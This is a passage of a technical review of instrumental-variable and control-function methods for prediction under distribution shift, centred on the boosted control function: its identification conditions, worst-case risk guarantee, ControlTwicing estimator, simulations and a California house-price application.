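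The assumption that a single disturbance drives X is also restrictive. If X = A + BZ and both A and B differ between people in unobserved ways, people with the same rank can have different combinations of A and B. In *Identification in Triangular Systems Using Control Functions*, Kasy derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a valid control function to exist. These conditions limit the number of dimensions in which people may differ in the first stage, and Kasy considers the required assumptions hard to justify in most applications.

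### General control functions

Puli and Ranganath ask which variables C, computed from X and Z, can serve as a control. Their theorem has three conditions:

- C and Z together determine X.
- Z is independent of C and H jointly.
- The instrument is strong enough to move X to any value, whatever the value of H.

Among people with the same C, X then varies only because of Z, and that variation is unrelated to H. Averaging E[Y | X = x, C] over C gives the mean outcome when X is set to x, with no assumption about the form of the outcome equation.

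The second condition involves H, so the data cannot confirm it. Checking that C is independent of Z is not enough. For example, let H and Z be independent fair coin tosses coded as −1 and 1, and let C = HZ. Then C and H are each independent of Z. Together, C and Z determine H, and therefore any X that depends only on H and Z. But among people with C = 1, H equals Z, so any variation Z produces in X is completely confounded by H.

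The first stage must therefore have a known form. If X is the sum of a function of Z and a function of H, and the analyst reconstructs X as a sum of the same kind, independence between C and Z implies the joint condition. The same holds if X is a product of the two functions and the analyst reconstructs it as a product.

The estimation method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct them. The first network computes C from X and Z, and the second reconstructs X from C and Z. A penalty on the mutual information between C and Z keeps them close to independent. The method then regresses Y on X and C. In simulations where confounder and treatment interact, it recovered the effect, while two-stage least squares, the classical control function and DeepIV did not. On high-dimensional benchmarks, it did about as well as DeepIV and DeepGMM.

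### Fitting the whole distribution

Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, do not compute a control variable at all. Their method, DIV, fits a model that can generate X and Y from Z:

X = g(Z, noise₁), Y = f(X, noise₂).

Both noise terms depend on a shared random input, which represents the hidden confounder. All the functions are neural networks, and they are trained to minimize the energy score, which measures how far simulated pairs (X, Y) are from observed ones and is lowest only when the two distributions match. To find the effect of setting X to x, the analyst sets X to x in the second equation and draws new noise, which gives the full distribution of outcomes as well as the mean.

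This answer can be wrong even when the fit to the training distribution is perfect. For general outcome equations, the identification theorem requires that X be strictly monotone in its noise and that Imbens and Newey's support condition hold. Holovchak and colleagues weaken the support condition by restricting the outcome to Y = f(βᵀX + noise), with f strictly monotone. Under further conditions on how Z changes the distribution of X, a discrete instrument can then be enough, even with fewer instruments than covariates. For example, if the outcome is linear in two covariates and Z takes two values, Z must do more than shift each covariate by a constant. The consistency proof covers only a linear model with one covariate and bounded variables.

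In a simulation of the two-covariate case, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients was 0.037 with 10,000 observations, against 0.116 for HSIC-X. Another simulation used

X = ½Z(α + 3H + e), Y = ½ log(1 + exp(2X − 3H + noise)),

where α controls how strongly Z shifts the mean of X. The mean squared errors of the estimated effect curves, averaged over 10 runs, were:

| Method | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
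|---|---|---|---|
| DIV | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| HSIC-X | 2.693 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Classical control function, with splines | 2.762 | 0.243 | 0.057 |
| DeepGMM | 1.158 | 0.274 | 0.005 |

At α = 0 the mean of X does not depend on Z, so the first-stage residual is X itself and adds no information to the classical method's regression. HSIC-X assumes additive outcome noise, which this design does not have, but the outcome has exactly the form that DIV's weaker theorem allows. In a second design, with additive noise, DIV no longer performed best. At α = 1 the classical control function had an error of 0.003, compared with 0.011 for HSIC-X and 0.014 for DIV.

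### Pretrained models as regression tools

*TabCF* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the rank of Imbens and Newey but replaces both regressions with a tabular foundation model, a transformer trained in advance on many synthetic data sets. Given a new data set, the model predicts a distribution for each case without further training. TabCF uses it once to predict the distribution of X from Z, which gives each person's rank, and again to predict the distribution of Y from X and the rank. It then averages over the ranks. The method still assumes that the first stage has a single disturbance that enters monotonically, and that there are people of every rank at every x.

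Chen and colleagues compared the methods in six simulated settings, pairing each of two first stages with each of three outcome equations. TabCF estimated the quantiles of the outcome much more accurately than DIV and an older quantile method, with the largest gains when f0 was periodic. It remained competitive when a bounded Z violated the support condition, although the evaluation covered only the central 90% of X values.

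Weak instruments were a greater problem. With a periodic outcome and an additive first stage, TabCF's squared error for the median was 5.51 when the coefficient of Z was 0.05 and 1.88 when it was 0.25. The corresponding errors for DIV were 7.32 and 4.95. TabCF's accuracy also did not always improve with more data, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limit on how much data a foundation model can take in at once.

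Computing the rank explicitly also allows two checks. First, the estimated rank should be uniformly distributed and independent of Z. If it isn't, the first stage fits poorly. Second, among people with the same X and the same rank, Y should not depend on Z. If it does, some assumption about the instrument or the control function is false, but passing this check does not prove the assumptions true.

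### What the estimators protect against

All of these estimators target the outcome under an intervention that sets X. Predicting with the mean of that outcome is guaranteed to be worst-case optimal only if the possible shifts include one that removes the confounding.

The risk of f0 also requires additive noise to stay constant under shifts in Z, so it is no longer constant when the effect of X varies with the confounder. In the schooling example, the average structural function is x, and predicting with it leaves the residual ½XV, whose size depends on Z. If Z has standard deviation k, the risk is (k² + 3)/4.

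| Predictor | k = 1, as in training | k = 3 | X assigned at random, same variance as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, x + x²/4 | 0.25 | 14.25 | 1.25 |
| Average structural function, x | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The average structural function still has much lower risk than least squares under the large shift, but its risk has tripled. These estimators also do not solve the problem of extrapolation beyond the training support.

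The control function γ0(V) cannot be used directly for prediction either, because computing V requires Z and the forecaster has only X. With several covariates, however, combinations of X that do not vary with Z can still carry information about V, as X2 did in the first section.

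## The boosted control function: definition, invariance and identification

The boosted control function (BCF) is the structural function f0 plus a prediction of part of the outcome noise from the combinations of covariates that Z does not affect. Gnecco and colleagues, who published the final version of the method in 2026, designed it for settings where the instruments cannot identify f0. They also derive when the training data still determine the BCF.

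### The model

The equations are the ones from the first section,

Y = f0(X) + U

X = M0 Z + V,

with Z independent of U and V jointly. The function f0 can be nonlinear, and the matrix M0 can have any rank. Gnecco and colleagues drop the classical requirement of at least as many instruments as covariates, so a model can have ten covariates and a single instrument.

In another respect, the model is stricter than the classical one. It requires Z to be independent of (U, V), while the classical model requires only that the mean of U given V not depend on Z. Under that weaker condition, the spread of U could grow with Z, and the risk of f0 itself would then change whenever Z shifted. Full independence rules this out and ensures that an intervention on Z changes X only along the columns of M0.

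The first stage does not have to be linear in the raw instrument. If X depends on a patient's age through a quadratic, the analyst can enter age and age squared as two components of Z. But the analyst must know the functions in advance because, as Christiansen and colleagues showed, an unrestricted first stage makes it impossible to determine how new values of Z would affect X.

A categorical Z also fits after recoding. Suppose hospitals A, B and C supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the records, and let μA, μB and μC be their mean covariates, measured from the overall mean. We code B as (1, 0), C as (0, 1) and A as (−0.6, −0.4), so that the code averages to zero. If M0 has columns μB and μC, then M0Z is the mean of X in each hospital. For A it is −0.6μB − 0.4μC, which equals μA because the weighted means sum to zero. Three hospitals can therefore shift the mean of X in at most two directions, however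 many covariates there are.

This requires that the distribution of X differ between hospitals only in its mean. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) points out that anchor regression has the same restriction, and studies a more general linear model in which environments can also rescale the noise. The restriction excludes, for example, a yes-or-no covariate whose frequency differs between hospitals, because two such distributions are never shifted copies of each other.

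The earlier variance-only example, X = Ze + H, shows how a violation can mislead. Its linear first stage gives M0 = 0, so an analyst who trusted the model would conclude that Z does not shift X and would use least squares, which is not invariant here. Unlike the BCF, HSIC-X can handle this instrument. The analyst can at least check for the problem by testing whether the estimated V is independent of Z.

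### When Z affects the outcome directly

An instrument in the usual sense acts on Y only through X. Here Z may also have a direct linear effect:

Y = g0(X) + β0ᵀZ + U.

The condition is that β0 = M0ᵀa for some vector a. Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced it for anchor regression under the name of projectability. Since M0Z = X − V, the direct effect is then aᵀ(X − V), and the outcome equation becomes

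Y = [g0(X) + aᵀX] + [U − aᵀV].

The first bracket is a function of X and the second is noise independent of Z, so the model still has its original form, with the first bracket as f0. This f0 is no longer the causal effect of X.

In the earlier example of a direct effect, with X = Z + V and Y = X + cZ + V, HSIC-X accepted the slope 1 + c, although the causal effect of X is 1. The slope 1 + c is still right for forecasting, because a shift in Z that raises X by one unit raises Y by 1 + c. It would give wrong forecasts only if something other than Z started to move X.

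Projectability can fail when Z has more components than M0 has independent columns. Let X = Z1 + Z2 + V and Y = X + Z1 + V. Raising Z1 by 1 and lowering Z2 by 1 leaves X unchanged but raises Y by 1, and no function of X can capture that change. Projectability always holds if the columns of M0 are linearly independent, which is usually the case with a few hospitals and many covariates.

In a linear model, the condition means that adding the covariances between Z and Y to the matrix of covariances between Z and X must not raise its rank. This rank comparison is unreliable when f0 is nonlinear, but the equations also imply that Z should not help predict the mean of Y once X and V are known, which can be checked instead.

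Z may affect the hidden confounder, as when some hospitals admit sicker patients. The model can allow this if hospitals differ only in average severity, severity enters both equations linearly, and the resulting effect on Y is projectable. A nonlinear direct effect of Z on Y, however, can violate the model. If Y = X + Z² + V and X = Z + V, substituting X − V for Z produces the term −2XV, so Y is no longer a function of X plus noise that is independent of Z.

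### Strong invariance

Gnecco and colleagues require a stronger invariance property than most estimators check. A function f has this property if the residual Y − f(X) has the same distribution under every shift in the set considered. This is the definition of an invariant predictor given at the start, but the methods discussed so far can check the residual only in the training data, and some of their checks are stricter than others.

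| Requirement on the residual | Where it came up | A function that meets it but not the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation with Z in training | Two-stage least squares | x + 0.1(x² − 2), in the first section's example |
| Mean zero at every training value of Z | NILE | A sawtooth, when Z takes three values |
| Independent of Z in training | HSIC-X | The same sawtooth, when Z takes two values |
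| Same distribution under every shift | BCF | None |

Once an intercept makes the residual's mean zero, each requirement implies the ones above it. The step from the last row to the third requires the set of shifts to include reweightings of the training values of Z. If the residual had a different distribution at some of those values, giving them more weight would change its overall distribution. For linear models the requirements are equivalent, as the first section showed.

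The sawtooth shows how far apart the last two rows can be. Let Z be −k or k with equal probability, let V be uniform between −k and k, and set X = Z + V and Y = V + W, where W is independent noise. X has no effect on Y, so f0 = 0. Now consider the function

s(x) = x − k for x > 0, and x + k for x < 0.

In training, X is positive exactly when Z = k, so s(X) recovers V without error. The residual is W, which is independent of Z and has lower variance than V + W, the residual of f0. Anyone looking for the most predictive function with an independent residual would choose s over f0.

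Then Z moves to 3k, so X lies between 2k and 4k. In that range s(x) = x − k, so s(X) = V + 2k and the residual is W − 2k. With k = 1 and W uniform between −1 and 1, the risk of the sawtooth rises from 0.33 to 4.33, while the risk of f0 stays at 0.67. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem on constant risk, which covers only values of Z that occurred in training. The sawtooth is an excellent predictor if Z is always −k or k, because the sign of X then determines Z, but this no longer holds when Z takes a third value.

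If the training data contain a third value, Z = 0, the independence test rejects the sawtooth but a test of the conditional mean does not, as in the first section's example. For k = 1, the training risk of the sawtooth is 1/3 plus the probability that Z = 0, and that of f0 is 2/3. So when Z = 0 makes up less than a third of the training data, choosing the most predictive function that satisfies the moment conditions favours the sawtooth over f0, and collecting more data does not change this.

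### The definition

To avoid depending on which values of Z happened to occur, the BCF uses the structure of the first stage. Suppose M0 has rank q and there are p covariates. Let R be a matrix whose p − q columns form an orthonormal basis of the directions perpendicular to every column of M0. Then RᵀM0 = 0, and therefore

RᵀX = RᵀV.

These p − q combinations of the covariates contain no trace of Z, and anyone who has X can compute them. The BCF is

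f*(x) = f0(x) + E[γ0(V) | RᵀX = Rᵀx],

where γ0(V) = E[U | V] is the control function from the previous section. Averaging γ0(V) in this way gives the same result as averaging U directly, so the second term is the best prediction of the outcome noise from RᵀX.

The least-squares predictor, f0(x) + E[U | X = x], differs from the BCF only in using all of X to predict the noise, including the directions that Z moves. If Z has no effect on X, then M0 = 0, R keeps all of X, and the BCF is the least-squares predictor. If Z moves X in every direction, R has no columns, so nothing remains to predict the noise with and the BCF is f0. Most applications with few instruments and many covariates will fall between these extremes.

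The residual of the BCF is U − E[U | RᵀV]. It depends only on U and V, so no shift in Z can change its distribution, even a shift to values not seen in training. Among the invariant predictors that add a function of RᵀX to f0, the BCF has the lowest squared error. However, if a shift moves X outside its training support, prediction requires knowing f* there too. Gnecco and colleagues therefore assume either that no shift moves X outside that support or that functions which agree on the support also agree wherever the shifts move X.

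The correction to f0 can be nonlinear. Let X1 = Z + V1 and X2 = Z + V2, with Z, V1 and V2 independent standard normals, and let U = V1² − 1. Z shifts both covariates equally, so their difference does not depend on Z. Given X1 − X2 = d, V1 has mean d/2 and variance ½, so the BCF adds (x1 − x2)²/4 − ½ to f0. This lowers the training risk from 2 to 1.5. A correction linear in x1 − x2 would not lower the risk, because V1² is uncorrelated with V1 − V2.

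### Two explanations, one predictor

Keep the same covariates and let Y = X1 + V1. The structural function is x1 and the control function is v1, so the mean of Y given X and V is

E[Y | X, V] = X1 + V1.

That sum is all that the data reveal about the two functions, and it has other splits. Because X1 − X2 = V1 − V2, the sum also equals

(2X1 − X2) + V2.

An analyst could therefore just as well report that the structural function is 2x1 − x2 and the control function is v2. In this second account, each unit of X2 lowers the outcome by one unit, whereas in the first X2 has no effect. Both accounts fit the training distribution perfectly, as does every mixture of the two. Requiring the residual to be independent of Z does not distinguish them either, because the residuals are V1 and V2, which are both independent of Z.

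Now compute the BCF from each. Given V1 − V2, the mean of V1 is half the difference and the mean of V2 is minus half of it. The first account gives

x1 + ½(x1 − x2) = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2,

and the second gives

2x1 − x2 − ½(x1 − x2) = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

The BCF is the same under both accounts. The second account adds a multiple of x1 − x2, which Z does not move, to the structural function and subtracts the same amount from the control function. Since x1 − x2 can be computed from X, the conditional mean of the control function changes by exactly the amount subtracted, which cancels the addition to the structural function. The training risk of the BCF is 0.5, half that of either structural function. Least squares reaches 0.33 because it also uses the direction that Z moves.

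### The condition for identification

The analyst knows M0 from the regression of X on Z, provided the components of Z are not collinear, and with it V and R. What remains uncertain is how E[Y | X, V] splits. Suppose a rival account adds a function h to f0 and a function g to γ0. It fits the data equally well if

h(X) + g(V) = 0

throughout the training distribution. This is more than a matter of curve fitting, because the rival is a complete model. With structural function f0 + h and noise U + g(V), it generates exactly the same X, Y and Z, and its noise is still independent of Z.

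The rival's BCF differs from the original by

h(x) − E[h(X) | RᵀX = Rᵀx].

This difference is zero exactly when h(X) can be computed from RᵀX. The BCF is therefore identifiable if and only if h depends on X only through RᵀX for every pair h and g that cancels in training, as Gnecco and colleagues prove. Identifying f0 itself would require the stronger condition that every such h be constant. In the example above, h(x) = x1 − x2 cancels with g(v) = −(v1 − v2), which prevents identification of f0 but not of the BCF.

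Nobody can check the condition by going through all pairs of functions. It helps to rewrite it. Since X = M0Z + V, cancellation means that

h(M0z + v) = −g(v)

for all values z and v that occur. If V stays fixed at v, then h must have the same value at every point to which Z can carry X. The question is whether these sets of points link up well enough to force h to be constant along the directions that Z moves. A continuous Z sweeps out a whole segment or region from each v. A categorical Z reaches only isolated points, and the gaps leave room for periodic functions such as the sin(πx) of the previous section. Gnecco and colleagues give a set of sufficient conditions for each case.

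### Categorical instruments

When Z is categorical, the conditions are that γ0 is linear and that the environments overlap, meaning some values of X can occur in more than one environment.

The linearity of γ0 applies to rival accounts as well, so g(v) = cᵀv for some vector c. In environment j, where X has mean μj, cancellation then gives

h(x) = −cᵀ(x − μj).

In every environment h is affine with the same slope. If environments i and j overlap, their expressions for h must agree at the shared values of x, which requires cᵀμi = cᵀμj. When a chain of overlaps connects all the environments, cᵀμj is the same for every j. The means average to zero, so this common value is zero. Hence c is perpendicular to every column of M0, and h(x) = −cᵀx depends only on the linear combinations of x that Z does not move. The BCF is therefore identified, but f0 is identified only up to a linear term of this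 form.

The two sawtooth examples differ in this overlap. When Z is −k or k and V is uniform between −k and k, one environment covers X from −2k to 0 and the other from 0 to 2k, so they meet only at 0. The sawtooth s(x) then cancels with g(v) = −v, and the training data do not determine the BCF. Adding the value Z = 0 creates an environment that covers −k to k and overlaps both others. Regressing Y on a function of X plus a linear function of V then has only one solution, f0 = 0 with control function v. The control-function regression therefore recovers f0 here, although the moment conditions alone favored the sawtooth.

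How believable are the conditions? Linearity of γ0 holds when U and V are jointly normal, and it can fail in models that look just as simple. Suppose the confounder is a disease that a patient either has or lacks, coded as H = 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X = Z + H + e and Y = f0(X) + H + noise, with e standard normal. Everything here is linear apart from f0. But V = H + e, and the best guess of H from V is

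γ0(v) = tanh(v),

an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. If the analyst insists on a straight line, the flexible estimate of f0 will absorb part of the remaining curve, and the BCF will be biased. Polynomial terms in V would reduce the problem, since the previous section showed that they also exclude periodic rivals.

*Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* also restricts how the control variable enters the regression, but allows its coefficient to change with x. For example, the mean outcome could be a(x) + b(x)v, with a and b unrestricted. In that case, the paper's sufficient condition for identification requires V to take at least two values at almost every x. With a categorical Z and one covariate, at least two environments must be able to produce each value of X. The BCF assumes the same coefficient for all x, so it needs only enough overlap to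 link the environments.

Overlap can also hold in theory but fail in practice. If V is normal, every environment can produce any value of X. But if Z is −5 or 5 and V is standard normal, only about three in ten million observations cross the midpoint between the two groups. A real sample would look like two separate clusters, and a flexible regression could fit a sawtooth function as well as the true f0.

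### Continuous instruments

If Z is continuous, we need not assume a particular shape for γ0. Gnecco and colleagues instead assume that the functions are differentiable and that the training support is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the support stays inside it.

Their argument extends the one for classical control functions. Differentiating h(M0z + v) = −g(v) with respect to z gives

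M0ᵀ∇h(x) = 0.

The gradient of h is perpendicular to every direction in which Z can shift X, so h does not change along those directions. Two points with the same value of Rᵀx differ by a linear combination of the columns of M0. Because the support is convex, it contains the line segment between them, and h is constant along that segment. So h has the same value at both points and therefore depends only on Rᵀx, as identification requires. In the example with two covariates, the equation becomes ∂h/∂x1 + ∂h/∂x2 = 0, and its solutions are exactly the functions of x1 − x2.

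A connected support was enough to identify f0 when Z moved X in every direction, but it is not enough here. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and moves only X1, and X2 = V2. When V2 is negative, V1 can lie anywhere between −6 and 6. When V2 is positive, V1 lies between −6 and −5 or between 5 and 6, with equal probability. The support of X is connected and U-shaped, with two arms at positive X2. Changing Z cannot move X1 from one arm to the other, so a rival model with x2² added to the structural function in the right arm only, and the same amount subtracted from the control function, fits the data equally well. Its BCF differs from the original by ½x2² in the right arm and by −½x2² in the left.

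The argument also works for a non-convex support, as long as the points of the support that share a value of Rᵀx always form a connected set. For example, a binary covariate that Z does not affect, such as a patient's sex, makes the support non-convex, but the argument still holds because points with the same Rᵀx always have the same sex. The argument can fail when the support has gaps along the directions in which Z shifts the covariates.

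Differentiability is also a mild assumption. Even without it, h must be constant over the whole region that can be reached from each v by varying Z, and neighbouring regions overlap. So a jump in the outcome at some dose threshold would not by itself prevent identification.

The linear first stage is a more doubtful assumption. Latitude and longitude are continuous, for example, but the average size or age of houses need not change linearly with them. If the true relation is X = Z² + V and Z is symmetric around zero, the linear regression gives M0 = 0, and the supposed BCF is just the least-squares predictor, which is not invariant to changes in Z. Adding Z² as a second component fixes this case. In general, the analyst has to choose the functions of Z before fitting, then check that the first-stage residuals no longer depend on Z.

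## The boosted control function: worst-case guarantee, estimation and tests

The BCF has the same risk under every shift in Z, but this alone does not make its worst-case risk the lowest possible. Gnecco and colleagues prove that if the possible shifts are strong enough, no predictor that lacks this invariance has a lower worst-case risk than the BCF.

### The theorem

The test distributions are those that interventions on Z can produce. The mean square of f0(X) must be bounded over this set. Two further conditions apply, one to the support of X and one to the strength of the shifts.

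As in the previous section, the support condition requires either that no shift moves X outside its training support, or that the values of each predictor in the class on that support determine its values outside it.

To state the condition on strength, define for each test distribution P

π(P) = E_P[(E_P[γ0(V) | X] − E_P[γ0(V) | RᵀX])²].

The first conditional mean predicts the outcome noise from all the covariates. The other uses only RᵀX, the combinations of covariates that Z does not move. So π(P) is the extra accuracy that the shifted part of X offers to a forecaster who knows P, and an invariant predictor has to give it up. Call it the price of invariance. The theorem requires the set to contain distributions whose price is arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that the BCF, f*, satisfies

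sup_P E_P[(Y − f*(X))²] = inf_f sup_P E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

The proof starts from the best predictor when P is known, which is the conditional mean of Y under P, f0(X) + E_P[U | X]. By the argument behind control functions, E_P[U | X] equals E_P[γ0(V) | X]. The BCF replaces this term with the prediction from RᵀX. For squared error, the risk of any function exceeds that of the conditional mean by the mean squared distance between them, which for the BCF is π(P).

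Let c be the constant risk of the BCF. For every P, no function has risk below c − π(P) under P, so every function's worst-case risk is at least c − π(P). If π(P) can be made arbitrarily small, every function's worst-case risk is at least c, and the BCF attains c.

This argument does not use the support condition, which matters only for learning f* from the training data.

### What invariance costs

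In the previous section's example with two covariates, X1 = Z + V1, X2 = Z + V2 and Y = X1 + V1. Let Z have standard deviation 1 in training and k at test time. Least squares on the training data gives (5/3)x1 − (1/3)x2. Its residual is (V1 + V2 − Z)/3, so its risk is 2/9 + k²/9. At every k, the BCF, 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, has risk 1/2 and the structural function, x1, has risk 1.

V1 is the sum of half the difference V1 − V2 and the average (V1 + V2)/2. The first part can be computed exactly from X1 − X2, and the BCF already uses it. The average of the two covariates is Z + (V1 + V2)/2, which measures the second part with noise Z. A forecaster who knew k could use this measurement to lower the risk by 1/(4k² + 2), so this is the extra risk that comes with the BCF's worst-case guarantee.

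| | k = 1 | k = 1.58 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares fitted at k = 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 11.33 |
| BCF | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Structural function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest possible risk if k is known | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Price of invariance | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

With no shift, the BCF's error is 1.5 times that of least squares. Their errors are equal at k = 1.58, and above k = 2.65 least squares also has a larger error than the structural function. At k = 10, even a forecaster who knew the test distribution could hardly improve on the BCF, because the variance of Z is so large that almost nothing can be learned from the average of the covariates.

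A forecaster who cares about average rather than worst-case error can use the same formula. The risk of least squares depends on k only through k², so over many periods least squares has a lower average risk than the BCF if the average of k² is below 2.5. If k is 1 in nine periods out of ten and 5 in the tenth, the average of k² is 3.4. Least squares then has an average risk of 0.60, which is higher than the BCF's, even though least squares does better in 90% of periods.

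### How strong is strong enough?

In the first section's example, X = Z + V and Y = X + V, the extra error falls to zero only as k grows without bound. This is typical of a first stage in which Z and V add up, because V stays part of X whatever happens to Z, and X therefore always carries some information about V. In the example, the covariance between X and V is 1 under every shift, so a straight line in X can explain at least 1/(k² + 1) of the variance of V, whatever the shape of the distribution of Z. The extra error can never be lower than that.

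Saengkyongam and colleagues' theorem on the best invariant function needs one intervention that removes the confounding from the shifted covariates, which additive instruments generally cannot do. The BCF theorem replaces this with a sequence of increasingly strong interventions. If V is normal, for example, the set only needs to contain a normal Z of every variance. The excess risk then tends to zero for any γ0 with finite variance.

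If shifts are limited, as most forecasters expect, the proof still bounds how far the BCF's worst-case risk can exceed the lowest possible one. Each shift in the set has a gap between the BCF's risk and the lowest risk any predictor can achieve under that shift, and the bound is the smallest of these gaps. In the example, if k can be at most 2, the smallest gap is 1/18, or 0.056, so no predictor can have a worst-case risk below 0.444. Anchor regression with γ = 4 achieves this minimum, compared with 0.5 for the BCF. If k turns out to be 10, however, the BCF's risk is still 0.5, while that of this anchor predictor is 1.63.

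Categorical instruments satisfy the strength condition less easily. If only the proportions of the training hospitals change, the variance of X stays bounded, so the BCF's excess risk usually stays above some positive number. The BCF's risk is still constant, but another predictor may have a lower maximum risk. Adding new hospitals with ever more extreme averages would satisfy the condition.

A single new hospital has one fixed value of Z, and a forecaster who knew that value could recover V from the covariates. The extra risk from not using V is therefore high for each hospital on its own. The conclusion can still hold, even though this appears to violate the strength condition. The risk on a mixture of hospitals is the average of the risks in each one, so adding all mixtures to the set does not change any predictor's worst-case risk. The extra risk then only has to be close to zero for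 some of the mixtures, and it is if they spread Z widely enough.

The conditions on strength and support are in tension. When Z and V are normal, X can take any value in training, so the support condition holds for every k. But in a training sample of 1,000, X1 typically ranges from about −4.6 to 4.6, and at k = 10 about two-thirds of its test values lie outside that range. There, the forecast depends on how the fitted functions extrapolate, as it did for NILE. A straight line extrapolates correctly in this example, but a random forest, which averages many regression trees, predicts a constant beyond its most extreme training points.

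### Estimating the first stage

The estimation procedure begins with the regression of X on Z, which gives an estimate of M0. An ordinary regression is not enough. Even if Z moves X in only two directions, sampling error makes the estimated matrix appear to have as many directions as there are instruments or covariates, whichever is fewer. Gnecco and colleagues therefore use reduced-rank regression, which minimizes

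Σ ‖xi − M zi‖²

over matrices M of rank at most q. The solution takes the fitted values of the ordinary regression and keeps only the q directions in which they vary most. The analyst chooses q from the data, then computes the first-stage residuals V̂ = X − M̂Z and a basis R̂ of the directions perpendicular to M̂.

If q is too low, R̂ includes a direction that Z moves, and the predictor is no longer invariant. If q is too high, R̂ leaves out a direction that Z does not move, and the predictor stays invariant in a large sample but may predict badly. In the example, the control-function regression could return x1, 2x1 − x2 or 3x1 − 2x2 as the structural function, because the data cannot distinguish between them. Their risks are 1, 1 and 5. The last step of the procedure turns all of them into the BCF only if R̂ contains the direction x1 − x2.

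Even with the right rank, small errors in M̂ matter under strong shifts. Suppose the regression estimates the effect of Z on X2 as 1.1 instead of 1, an error of one standard error in a sample of 100. The procedure then treats 1.1x1 − x2 as unaffected by Z, although it still contains 0.1Z. If every other step is exact, the risk at k = 10 is 0.70 instead of 0.50. At k = 1 it is 0.45, slightly below the BCF's risk, so the mistake would look like an improvement on a validation set drawn from the training distribution.

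### ControlTwicing and the final regression

The next step fits Y as the sum of a function of X and a function of V̂. Many flexible methods cannot fit such a sum directly. For example, a random forest given both X and V̂ would split on both within the same tree, so there would be no separate function of X to extract.

Gnecco and colleagues' algorithm, ControlTwicing, avoids this by alternating between separate fits on X and V̂, each fitted to the part of Y that the other has not explained. The name comes from "twicing", which they credit to John Tukey in 1977 and which means smoothing the data, smoothing the residuals, and adding the two curves. The fits can use any regression method, and they mention ridge regression, the lasso, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

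In the first section's example, the alternation starts with least squares of Y on X, which gives a slope of 1.5. Regressing the residuals on V gives a coefficient of 0.5, and regressing Y − 0.5V on X then gives a slope of 1.25. Each round halves the distance to the structural slope of 1, so the next gives 1.125.

Convergence is slower when the instrument is weaker, because each round multiplies the error by the squared correlation between X and V. That factor is 0.5 here, but with X = 0.05Z + V it is 0.9975, so halving the error takes about 280 rounds. An analyst who stops after a few rounds would report something close to least squares, and could easily mistake the small changes between rounds for convergence.

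Overfitting can cause a similar failure. If the first fit reproduces the training outcomes almost exactly, the residuals are close to zero and leave almost no variation for V̂ to explain. The alternation then stops at an overfitted least-squares fit. Computing the residuals on held-out observations avoids this.

When Z is categorical, the fit on V̂ should be linear even if the fit on X is a forest, because the identification result for categorical Z assumes that γ0 is linear.

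The final regression predicts the outcome noise from R̂ᵀX. Its target can be either the fitted control function or the residual Y − f̂(X), because both have the same conditional mean given RᵀX in the population. The predictor adds this regression to f̂ and takes only X as input, so Z and V̂ are not needed after training.

### Simulations

In their first experiment, Gnecco and colleagues used random forests on simulated data with ten covariates and five instruments, and shifted Z at test time by a strength k up to 10. Five instruments leave at least five combinations of the covariates for predicting the noise. The BCF estimator predicted better than standard methods when the test distribution differed from the training distribution.

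This shows that the procedure can work with an off-the-shelf learner in a moderate number of dimensions. However, the data came from the model the method assumes, with a linear first stage and additive noise, so the experiment does not test how the procedure performs when those assumptions fail.

A second experiment tested how well the procedure recovers M0 as the smallest singular value of M0 shrinks. Each singular value measures how strongly Z moves X along the corresponding direction. When a singular value is close to zero, this movement is hard to distinguish from sampling error, and a reduced-rank regression may drop that direction.

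Missing a weak direction need not make the forecasts worse. Suppose X = 0.05Z + V and Y = X + V, and the analyst overlooks Z and uses least squares. The slope is then almost 2 and the risk is about 0.0025k². At k = 10 the risk is 0.25, well below the structural function's risk of 1, because Z has moved X by only half a standard deviation of V. The two risks are equal at about k = 20, and at k = 100 the risk of least squares is 25. The harm therefore depends on the singular value multiplied by the size of the future shift. A direction too weak to detect in training is dangerous only if Z later moves far beyond its training range.

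### House prices in California

The third experiment used California housing data that Pace and Barry compiled from census records in 1997. The data cover 20,640 block groups, which are small census areas, and the task is to predict the median house value in each. The covariates include median income and the age of the houses. Latitude and longitude served as Z, so location was available for training but not for prediction.

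Gnecco and colleagues split the data geographically, so that the test areas were absent from training. They report that the BCF estimator outperformed the classical methods under these shifts and had similar accuracy otherwise. The similar accuracy is notable because, in theory, invariance reduces accuracy when nothing shifts. The reduction is small if the directions that location affects add little information about the outcome noise beyond what the other directions provide.

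In the December 2024 version of the paper, the only benchmarks for the housing data were a constant and a least-squares fit with boosted trees. Beating the constant shows only that a method has learned something that carries over to a new area. Boosted trees, a sequence of many small trees each fitted to the errors of those before it, are harder to beat. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues note that methods designed for shifts in hidden confounding often do worse than boosting on real tabular data with such shifts. They explain this by saying that boosting can infer stable environments from the data by itself. Beating boosted trees is therefore a real achievement, but it does not show whether a simpler robust method, most obviously anchor regression with the same covariates, would have done as well. According to the abstract of the final version, published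 in 2026, Gnecco and colleagues compare the BCF with both least squares and robust approaches.

Incomes in California do not fit the linear first stage, an assumption the previous section questioned. They are high around San Francisco and in parts of Los Angeles and lower in the Central Valley, and no linear function of latitude and longitude can follow that pattern. The analyst could add squares and products of the coordinates to Z, but polynomials are least reliable outside the training area, where the forecasts are needed.

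Location also affects prices directly, through the climate, the sea and the distance to jobs. The model allows a direct effect that is linear and projectable. With two coordinates and six other covariates, projectability is likely to hold, but linearity is less plausible. California's coast runs roughly from north-west to south-east, so a linear combination of latitude and longitude gives a crude measure of distance from the sea. However, the premium for living near the sea is concentrated in the first few miles.

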